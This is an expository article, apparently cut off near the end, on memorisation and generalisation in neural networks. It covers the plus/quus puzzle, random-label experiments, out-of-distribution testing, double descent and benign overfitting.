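# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks, and how to measure how far learned behaviour extends

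## What it means to memorise and to generalise

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set from examples during training. A trained network memorises when its answers rely on stored information about particular training examples. It generalises when it correctly answers cases it was not trained on. Most networks do some of both, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside because a correct answer looks the same however the network reached it.

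The difference between memorising and generalising matters most when people use a network on cases its makers did not foresee. It also matters for privacy and copyright, because a network that has stored a document may be able to reproduce it.

### Training, testing and the gap

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a simple fixed function to the results. The output is the next layer's input. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes this step as $x_{\ell+1} = \phi(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$. The entries of all the $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the network's parameters, and they start out more or less random.

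Suppose we want to train a network to add two whole numbers. The training set is a list of sums with their answers, such as 23 + 31 = 54, and a loss function measures how wrong each output is. Training calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the average loss on the training set, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure specifies how to add, so the network can lower the loss by any method its parameters allow, including storing the answers. Language models are trained the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word or piece of a word as the answer.

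Low loss on the training set is therefore weak evidence about new cases. The usual check is to train the network on one part of the data and score it on the rest, the held-out test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Both parts come from one source, the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible case. For a trained network $f$, let $R_S[f]$ be its average loss on the $n$ training cases and $R[f]$ its expected loss on a fresh case from the source:

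$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)\right]$$

The generalisation gap is a model's expected loss over the data distribution minus its average loss on the training set, $\Delta_{\text{gen}}(f) = R[f] - R_S[f]$. We cannot compute $R[f]$ exactly, so we estimate it with the average loss on held-out data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimated gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, as *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) notes.

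*Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 1,649,402 parameters correctly classified all 50,000 training photographs and 85.75% of held-out photographs, a gap of 14.25 percentage points. Adding randomly cropped copies of the photographs and a penalty on large weights to the training reduced the gap to 10.95 points, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

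A network with a small gap between training and test error can still perform badly. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, whose gap is small because it does badly on both sets.

A larger held-out test can rule out smaller error rates. If a network's true error rate is $\epsilon$, the chance that it makes no mistake on $n$ independent cases is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. If it makes no mistake on 1,000 held-out sums, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. A network that gets one sum in 10,000 wrong would still pass that test about nine times in ten. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test scores to choose the network, but according to the Max Planck essay, practitioners have long put their test sets on the internet and competed over them.

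### A lookup table and a rule

If both numbers in each sum are whole numbers from 0 to 56, there are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs. We draw 2,600 of them at random for training and hold out the other 649.

One possible learner stores the 2,600 training sums in a table and returns nothing for any other pair of numbers. Another adds column by column. Both score 100% on the training pairs, so further testing on those pairs cannot distinguish them. On the held-out pairs, the table scores 0% and the adder scores 100%.

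Even in this small case, the table's score depends on how the tester chooses the pairs. If the tester drew pairs from the whole source without removing the stored ones, about four in five would already be in the table, and it would score about 80%. If the table also tried each pair in reverse order, so that a stored 31 + 23 served for 23 + 31, it would get about 79% of the held-out pairs right. It would be using the fact that order doesn't affect a sum, but it still couldn't add. Holding out both orders of each pair together would bring its score back to zero. Recall, meaning producing an answer from stored cases or close variants of them, can therefore score well on a held-out test that looks fair.

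### Plus and quus

The adder seems safe from this kind of trouble, but its perfect score is compatible with something odd. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now meets the sum 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person may always have meant another function, "quus", which Sanson (2014), in *Meaning and Rule-Following*, sets out as follows:

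$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On that reading the right answer was 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits plus and quus equally well.

All 3,249 pairs in the addition example, including the held-out ones, also fit both addition and quus. A network that computes quus would have exact fit, a perfect held-out score and a gap of zero. Quus is one of infinitely many such functions, since the cut-off could be 58 or a billion and the answers beyond it could be anything. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which uses the puzzle to study how networks handle longer inputs, concludes that any function that fits the examples is a possible way to continue them. In the theory of learning under changed conditions, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) similarly shows that where test inputs could never have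 come from the training source, the source leaves the function from inputs to answers arbitrary.

Kripke made a more radical claim, about meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), his sceptic grants full knowledge of a person's past behaviour and mental states and still finds no fact that makes "plus" mean addition. Most readers distinguish this from ordinary doubt about whether the future will resemble the past. For trained networks, it is enough to accept the modest part of the argument, that finitely many right answers do not single out one function.

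A network might learn plus rather than quus because plus is simpler. Kripke rejects simplicity as an answer to the sceptic, but it is a reasonable basis for predicting what a network will learn, provided that training favours simple functions. A preference among functions that fit the data equally well is called a bias of the learner, and the claim that training has this particular bias needs its own evidence. What counts as simple also depends on how the network is built. A network that can output only two digits cannot return 125, whatever it has learned about smaller sums.

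The other reply is to run the network on 68 + 57. This is an advantage over Kripke's case, where the dispute is about what somebody meant in the past. If the network returns 125, that rules out the version of quus with its cut-off at 57, but the sceptic can then raise the cut-off. Kripke makes the same move against the idea that a person's dispositions fix the meaning of "plus". He redefines quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition about. Networks have such limits too, because they accept only inputs up to a certain size. Further tests can therefore rule out higher cut-offs, but not all of them.

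Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models and conclude that success on held-out cases, or on any chosen set of shifted ones, is not sufficient evidence that a model has acquired a rule. This seems logically right, though by the same standard no finite series of tests could show that a person has acquired a rule either. They also offer a more usable criterion. A system that has learned the rule for addition should keep working on longer numbers, or at worst decline gradually as memory or precision runs short. A sudden collapse just past the training lengths suggests that it learned something tied to those lengths. Their own addition models collapsed in this way. Such a collapse shows that the network as a whole fails to compute addition on long inputs, but it is less clear evidence about the cause, since the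 network's way of representing digit positions can also break down at those lengths.

The claim that a network "has learned the rule" always depends on an assumed bias or on further tests, and it is more informative to ask over what range of cases the network behaves as the rule requires.

### How far a test reaches

The generalisation gap covers only a small part of that range. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that large networks which generalise well in this narrow sense "can fail dramatically even with small changes in the environment". Data is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, or from the same source with different frequencies.

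The main division among OOD tests is whether their cases stay within the support of the source, which *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) defines as the set of cases with probability above zero. A density shift changes how often kinds of case occur, but all of them could have occurred in training. A support shift introduces kinds of case that could not have occurred. *Contextures* (2025) calls these subpopulation shift and domain generalisation, respectively. In both, the right answer to any given question stays fixed and only the mix of questions changes, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as covariate shift. If "+" came to mean addition on a twelve-hour clock, the right answers would change, and a model that did ordinary addition perfectly would fail.

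The table below lists tests in rough order of distance from the training data. The last column describes a system that could pass the test without having learned the rule for addition.

| What the test changes | In the addition example | What could pass without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same cases | 23 + 31, a training pair | The lookup table |
| New cases from the same source | The 649 held-out pairs | Quus |
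| Density shift | Held-out pairs with both numbers above 50, about 1% of the source | Quus |
| Support shift | 68 + 57, and other pairs with a number from 57 to 99 | A quus with its cut-off at 100 |
| New combinations of familiar parts | A number in the thirties plus one in the forties, after training without any such pair | Interpolation between neighbouring stored sums |
| Longer or harder cases | Two twenty-digit numbers | A quus with a much higher cut-off |
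| New tasks | "Which number added to 31 gives 50?" | A second lookup table, for subtraction |

Density shift can expose memorisation that barely lowers the score on an ordinary held-out test. For example, a network might add correctly everywhere except where both numbers exceed 50, a corner of 36 pairs, and have simply stored the 29 or so training pairs in that corner. It would score 100% on the training set and about 99% on the held-out test, but zero on a test made up of unseen pairs from the corner.

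The order is only approximate. Strictly speaking, new combinations are a kind of support shift in which every part is familiar and only the pairing is new, and they may be easier than a large step beyond the numbers seen in training. The boundary between density shift and support shift is also less clear in practice than in theory. If the source gives twenty-digit sums any probability above zero, a test on them is a density shift, even though the training set contains none.

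Whether a case lies within the training support also depends on how it is described. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, generated arithmetic programs of up to six operations and placed each one in two spaces, one based on its written structure and the other on the shape of the function it computes. In each space they drew a boundary around the centre that enclosed 80% of the programs, trained networks on programs inside it and tested them on programs outside. A program can lie outside the boundary in structure but well inside it in behaviour, so "outside the training support" has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen the space. Similarly, 68 + 57 is new as a pair of numbers even though all four of its digits appeared in training.

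Researchers have to estimate the source's probabilities when the data are real photographs or text. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) trains a classifier to tell the original images from the shifted ones and uses its output to estimate how likely an image is under each source. It counts an image as out of support when the image is more than five times as likely under the shifted source as under the original. This threshold is workable but looser than requiring zero probability under the original source. The method still requires access to the original data. Voigt and colleagues complain that, for models trained on much of the internet, outsiders often cannot tell how far a test lies from what the model has seen, and so cannot place it in the table.

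### Doing both at once

*SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a survey of the definitions in use, regards memorising and generalising as both crucial to learning. It objects to treating them as opposites, as textbooks often do, and to equating memorisation with overfitting, the stage of training at which performance on new data gets worse. The network with the stored corner does both, since it adds by rule on most pairs and recalls the answers for a few. People also do both when they learn the multiplication table by heart and work out larger products on paper.

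Memorising is sometimes the right thing to do. No rule yields the capital of France, and *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) gives it as an example of something a system should memorise. The paper adds that some tasks, such as proving theorems, need both stored facts and general methods. There is also no sharp border between memorisation and generalisation. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scale that runs from repeating a fact, through imitating a person's style, to writing a new story, and treats memorisation as learning with only a little generalisation.

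The word "memorise" also has several senses, which are easy to confuse because one network can satisfy some and not others. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) traces these senses to two motives, since some researchers worry about private data leaking and others want to explain performance on new cases. If a network can reproduce the training line "23 + 31 = 54" word for word, it has memorised the line in the sense that matters for privacy and copyright. In another sense, it has memorised the line only if its answer depends on having seen that line, which can be tested by retraining the network without it and checking whether the network still returns 54. A network that has learned to add will still do so, and so it may have memorised the line in the first sense but not in the second.

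*Patterns, predictions, and actions* proves that the expected generalisation gap equals a network's average dependence on single training cases, meaning how much worse it does on a case when a different case from the same source replaces that case in the training set. When a pair is replaced, the lookup table loses its answer to that pair, but the adder can still answer it.

In a third sense, to memorise is to fit noise in the training data. Suppose the training set contains the misprint "23 + 31 = 45", and the network returns 45 for that sum. Neither the rules of addition nor the other sums give this answer, so the network must have learned it from the misprint. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) makes the general point that a learner that cannot predict an answer without seeing it has to memorise that answer to fit it. A network can memorise this misprint and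 still add every other pair correctly.

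## 2016: networks fit random labels

In 2016 five researchers working at Google trained networks to classify photographs after replacing every label with a random one, and the networks learned nearly all of the random labels. This result was hard to reconcile with learning theory, which explained good performance on new cases by a learner's inability to fit random labels.

### Why a very flexible learner should fail

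If a learner can fit any set of answers, its success in fitting the true ones gives no reason to expect success on new cases, because it would have fitted false answers just as well. A learner that can fit only a few of the possible sets of answers, and still fits the true ones, has probably found a real pattern. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) gives the textbook form of this view, which is that a model with more parameters than training examples can memorise each example and will then do badly on new data.

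Contrary to the textbook, successful networks already had far more parameters than training examples, and larger ones often generalised better, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out. Some theorists had noticed this puzzle, which *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces back to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996 and by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014.

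Learning theory makes the argument exact by counting labellings. With two possible labels, $n$ cases have $2^n$ possible labellings. Let $H$ be the class of functions that a network can compute under some setting of its parameters. The growth function $\Pi_H(n)$ is the largest number of different labellings that functions in $H$ can produce on any set of $n$ cases. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest $n$ for which $\Pi_H(n) = 2^n$, which is the size of the largest set of cases that functions in $H$ can label in every possible way.

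Slides for a 2018 course at ISTA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, give a standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every function $f$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R[f] \le R_S[f] + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \Pi_H(n)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_S[f]$ is the error rate on the training set and $R[f]$ the expected error rate on a new case.

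Suppose there are 50,000 training cases, no training errors and $\delta = 0.05$. Suppose first that each case is a single number and that $H$ contains only rules that label a number "yes" if it is above some threshold $t$. Such a rule can give one number either label, but it can never label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so the VC dimension is 1. Varying $t$ produces only 50,001 labellings of 50,000 numbers. The two square roots are about 0.021 and 0.005, and the bound guarantees an error rate below 2.6% on new cases.

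If $H$ can produce all $2^{50{,}000}$ labellings, the first square root becomes $\sqrt{2\log 2} \approx 1.18$. More data does not help, because $n$ cancels. The bound then guarantees only an error rate below about 118%, which is true of every classifier, so theorists call it vacuous.

Large networks fall into the second case. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers has a VC dimension between $c\,WL\log(W/L)$ and $C\,WL\log W$, for constants $c$ and $C$. A network with 1.6 million weights has over thirty weights for each of 50,000 photographs, and the factor $L\log(W/L)$ raises the lower bound further, so its VC dimension exceeds 50,000 unless $c$ is very small.

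The VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of cases, and real photographs might be harder to label arbitrarily. Rademacher complexity deals with this by using the actual training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is a random label, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is $+1$ when the function's output matches the label and $-1$ when it does not. The formula therefore measures how well the best function in the class matches random labels, averaged over draws of those labels. A function that matches three quarters of the labels scores 0.5, and one that matches all of them scores 1. In the corresponding bound, $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H)$ replaces the first square root, so if a class can fit every random labelling, the bound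 on its error is again 100% or more.

Both measures cover every function the network could produce under some setting of its parameters. Training might reach only a small, well-behaved subset of these functions, in which case the true complexity would be much lower. The random-label experiments tested this possibility.

### The experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, adapted a randomisation test from statistics. They made a copy of CIFAR-10 in which each of the 50,000 training photographs had a random label from the ten classes, so a dog might be labelled as an aeroplane. They trained the same networks on both versions with the same settings. Each photograph in the copy kept the same random label throughout training.

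They used small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. They also used two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), stacks of layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. For a larger test, they trained the full-sized Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

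| Network and data | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

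After training on random labels, test accuracy was at the level of guessing, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. This was inevitable because the training labels held no information about the test photographs. The high training accuracy was surprising. Even on ImageNet, a network learned 95% of more than a million random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings to help it.

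The networks also fitted the whole training set when only some of the labels were random, whatever the share. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. At intermediate shares, a single network therefore learned the pattern in the correct labels and also memorised the random ones.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the images in three ways. First, they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which loses no information but breaks up the local shapes that convolutional filters detect. Next, they rearranged each image differently, which preserved little more than its mix of colours. Finally, they replaced the images with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. The networks reached zero training error in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues give no test accuracies for these runs, though no classifier could beat guessing on pure noise.

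Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The loss on random labels hardly moved at first, then fell quickly. It began to fall sooner on noise images than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of cats do and so are easier to tell apart. Smooth, fast training therefore does not show that a network has found a pattern.

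The remaining defence of the old view was regularisation, meaning measures that push training towards simpler functions. Zhang and colleagues tested three: weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which randomly switches off part of a layer during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures. Networks still generalised fairly well without them. The small Inception network lost only about three points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained without random cropping and weight decay. On ImageNet, removing all three measures had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, although with augmentation alone it was 72.95%.

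Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With weight decay, the small Inception network and the three-layer MLP still fitted every random label on CIFAR-10, though AlexNet failed to fit them at all. With random cropping, the small Inception network fitted 99.93% of them after a change of settings and longer training. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with both dropout and weight decay fitted 91% of the random labels. Regularisation affects how well a network generalises, and the effect is large on ImageNet, but it cannot be the main reason that networks generalise.

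### A network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few weights. For any $n$ distinct points $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in $d$ dimensions and any labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, some two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights returns exactly those labels. The network computes

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\ 0)$$

We first project each point onto a direction $a$, which turns it into a single number, $x_i = \langle a, z_i \rangle$. Almost any direction gives every point a different number, and we can order the points so that $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$. We then choose thresholds between these numbers, with $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Hidden unit $j$ outputs zero for every point below its threshold, so only the first unit has a nonzero output for the first point, only the first two for the second, and so on.

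The last step is to set the output weights one at a time. Suppose three points project to 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the arbitrary labels are 1, 0 and 1. The first point requires $0.5w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second requires $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$. The third requires $2.5 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 6 + 0.5w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 10$. Each new unit corrects the output for its own point without changing the outputs for earlier points. In matrix terms, the equations are $Aw = y$, where $A$ is lower triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so they always have a solution.

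The network has $d$ weights for the direction, $n$ for the thresholds and $n$ for the outputs. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, $d$ is 2,352 and the total is 102,352. The small Inception network had sixteen times as many weights.

Nothing in this construction makes the network accurate between its training points. In the example, a new point that projects to 2.5 gets the output $-2$, although its neighbours have the labels 0 and 1. The proof shows that a memorising solution exists for networks of modest size, but not that training would find it. The experiments show that ordinary training does find one when the labels can be fitted only by memorising them.

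### What follows

The small Inception network had a generalisation gap of 14.25 percentage points on true labels and 90.22 on random labels. The architecture, number of parameters, photographs and training settings were the same in both cases, so no quantity that depends only on these can explain why the first gap was small. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, their 2021 republication, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general test for proposed measures of generalisation. A measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot be a good one.

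VC dimension fails the test because it ignores the data altogether. Rademacher complexity uses the inputs but ignores the true labels, and it must be close to its maximum of 1 because training found functions that fit random labels. (The experiments used ten classes and the definition uses two, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same result for two.) Uniform stability, a limit on how much replacing any one training example can change a learner's results, also ignores the labels. The average dependence on single training examples, which equals the expected gap, does take the labels into account, but researchers have found it hard to calculate in advance.

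The bounds are still true, but they don't distinguish a network that is right 86% of the time from one that is guessing, because both have error rates below 118%. A bound that takes account of the labels, or of the particular function that training finds, could still be informative, and theorists have since put much effort into finding one. Progress has been slow. According to a 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, such bounds are rarely below 1 when calculated with real values.

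The experiments also do not show that networks trained on true labels only memorise. A table of stored photographs would score about 10% on unseen ones, whereas the small Inception network scored 85.75%. The network had the capacity to store all its training data, but it evidently did something else as well. Training on random labels cannot show how much it also stored.

The same puzzle arises in models other than neural networks. Zhang and colleagues fitted the handwritten digits of MNIST with a kernel method, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Finding the weights means solving one large system of linear equations, and this would fit any other labels just as exactly. The method still misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits, and adding regularisation did not reduce this error.

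### Real data and noise

Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can fit random labels, where there is no pattern to learn. Arpit and colleagues asked whether networks learn real data in the same way. They defined memorisation as whatever a network does when trained on noise, and looked for differences in what it does when trained on real data.

A learner that stores examples one by one should find them all about equally hard. One experiment tested this by training an MLP on MNIST for a single pass through the data, from 100 different random starts, and recording how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real digits, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, which suggests that the easy ones share patterns that the network learns early. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were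 no larger than expected by chance.

They also measured how much each training example influenced the loss later in training. On real data only some of the examples had much influence, while on random data almost all of them did. We would expect this if examples that share a pattern can replace one another. The test used a very small network and 1,000 shrunken images of digits, so it is weaker evidence about large networks than the first test.

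The best-known part of the reply by Arpit and colleagues concerns the order in which networks learn. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy on held-out examples. It peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as the network fitted the random labels.

Over the same period the learned function became more complicated, as measured by the share of images whose predicted class would flip under a change too small for a person to notice. This share is high when the boundaries between classes run close to many images, and it rose sharply once the network started to fit the noise. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about the order of learning, and also finds that separately trained networks resemble each other more when their labels contain less noise.

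Arpit and colleagues disagreed with Zhang and colleagues about regularisation. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout in particular made networks fit random labels much more slowly, while hardly affecting accuracy on real data. The two sets of results are compatible, because regularisation may delay the memorisation of noise long enough to matter even if it cannot ultimately prevent it.

These results make it very unlikely that networks treat real photographs as they treat noise, but they don't rule out that a network stores some information about individual photographs. By Arpit and colleagues' definition, a network that learned the common patterns and then stored a few hundred odd cases would look quite unlike one trained on noise, even though it would have memorised those cases. Their work also leaves open why training finds simple patterns first, and they say it is unclear why networks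 find solutions that generalise.

### Random labels as an instrument

Researchers have since used random labels to study where memorisation happens in a network and how much of it there is. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the original experiment with data augmentation. They cropped, flipped, recoloured and blended the pictures, and each altered copy kept the random label of its original. To see what a network had learned, they examined the features it computed partway through instead of its output. They restored the training pictures' true labels, then classified each test picture by a vote among the 20 training pictures with the closest features.

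For ResNet18, a convolutional network, this vote was correct 40.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any training. After training on random labels without augmentation, it was correct only 12.4% of the time, so fitting the labels had made the features much worse. With augmentation it was correct 76.2% of the time, compared with 91.3% when the network was trained on true labels, also with augmentation. The network trained on random labels with augmentation still fitted all of those labels on the original pictures, but in its last layers. The earlier layers held useful features and showed almost no trace of the random labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorisation.

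Their explanation is that augmentation multiplies the training set until the network can no longer store every picture separately. It then has to treat the copies of one picture as the same thing, and features unaffected by cropping and colour changes are also good for recognising objects. To support this, they gave each altered copy its own random label. With enough copies, the network could no longer fit the labels in the available time.

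In a second, more surprising check, they replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs with 50 different photographs of the same true class. These ought to have been more informative, but the vote was right only 12.4% of the time, compared with 54.7% for ordinary altered copies of the same 1,000 photographs. The 50,000 separate photographs were few enough for the network to store one by one.

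Benign memorisation is easy to overstate, because the network's own answers were still no better than guessing and the vote needed the true labels. The augmentations also add knowledge, because people chose them as changes that leave a cat looking like a cat. But the result shows that a network can fit random labels and still hold useful information in its internal representations. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise found that networks trained on shuffled labels contain information that can predict the true labels much better than the networks' own outputs do.

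Researchers can also use random labels to measure memorisation while a network trains normally. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training picture a fixed random label in addition to its true one, and added a second output layer, or head, to predict the random label from the network's features. Errors on the random labels update only this head, so the rest of the network trains exactly as it would without it. If the head predicts the random labels well, the features must contain enough detail to distinguish individual pictures.

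On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the head predicted the correct label for about 70% of images by the end of training. Its accuracy began to rise just before training and test accuracy diverged. A head attached after the first layer got almost none right, but heads attached to later layers did much better. As a control, Becker and colleagues trained a head on the features of an untrained network. It failed, so the head was not simply memorising the pictures by itself.

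Larger heads recovered more labels from the same kind of network, so the 70% is not an absolute amount of memorisation. Becker and colleagues present head accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, but the analogy is loose because Rademacher complexity concerns the best function in the whole class, while the head uses features that the network learned for another purpose. The measure is more convincing for comparing layers, or stages of training, with the same type of head.

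Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the head succeeded. When they applied the penalty only to the last layer, heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate, so some of the memorisation had moved to those layers. Test accuracy on ImageNet still rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes, the same penalty left training accuracy unchanged but lowered test accuracy.

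They suggest that the difference depends on how well the training set covers each class. With many examples, a network that cannot pick out individual ones has to learn what the class has in common. With few examples, their similarities may be accidental, and a new picture may be easier to recognise by its likeness to one stored example. When they trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only on large subsets, even though the heads showed more memorisation on smaller ones. A network can fit wrong labels only by memorising them, and when they added wrong labels to the training set, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

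## From 2017: explaining why networks that can memorise still generalise

A network that can fit random labels has many ways to fit the true ones exactly, and some of them give useless answers on new cases. Since 2017 theorists have tried to explain why training so often finds one that generalises. Much of the progress has come from linear models, which show the same behaviour and are simple enough to solve by hand.

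### Double descent

In the textbook view, test error traces a U as a model gets more parameters, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit accidents of the training sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error for still larger models. They trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a model that computes $N$ fixed random features of each picture and learns only a weight for each feature. Test error first traced the U, rising to a sharp peak at $N = 10{,}000$, where the model first fitted the training set exactly but could not classify new digits at all. With more features, test error fell again and ended up below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent, and also found it in two-layer networks and in averages of decision trees.

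The peak occurs when there are as many features as training cases, because only one set of weights then matches every label, and it may need huge weights on barely relevant features. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Each added feature gives more ways to fit the labels with small weights. In an example with ten data points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the scaled norm from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

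Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same peak in convolutional networks and in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They argued that the peak's position does not depend on the parameter count alone. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of training cases on which it reaches roughly zero training error, and predicted that the peak occurs when this number is close to the actual number of cases. Training for longer can therefore take a network through the peak, which they confirmed on data that included wrong labels. More data can also push a network into the peak. For example, some transformers translated German into English worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than after training on 4,000.

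Evidence from large image networks favours this definition over counting parameters. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting the training data exactly takes about as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of classes, which is about a billion for ImageNet. Yet Inception V3, which has about 24 million parameters, had already learned 95% of the random labels assigned to ImageNet images. Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis is still imprecise, because they don't say how far from the peak a network must be to avoid its effects.

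Wrong labels make the peak much higher. With correct labels, Nakkiran and colleagues' networks showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10, though they showed a peak on CIFAR-100. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested how much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted network. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, where the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 10% and has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$. Near the peak, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they made wrong predictions with high confidence. Cheng and Spiegel then used a noisy form of training to sample networks roughly in proportion to how plausible they are given the data, and averaging the samples' predictions gave a loss of 2.303.

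The sampled networks need not fit the training labels exactly, so this comparison changes two things at once. Averaging ordinary trained networks was less effective. With 20% of labels random, removing the rise in error took about 32 networks, and with all labels random, averaging 16 still left a rise in loss.

Parameter count may also be a misleading measure of a model's complexity. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measures effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine, and finds that it rises and falls with test error. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) finds that bigger networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on unseen cases, which would make the second descent compatible with the classical U-shaped curve of test error against complexity.

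Double descent has limited practical importance. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that suitable regularisation removes the peak, and that the peak generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models. Double descent is mainly useful as evidence that fitting the training data exactly is most harmful when a model is only just able to do it.

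### Fitting noise without much harm

A model that fits wrong labels exactly and still predicts well shows benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest-norm exact fit. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ holds the labels, the weights are

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

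Gradient descent on the squared error finds this solution if the weights start at zero, because every update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only one exact fit is a sum of such multiples.

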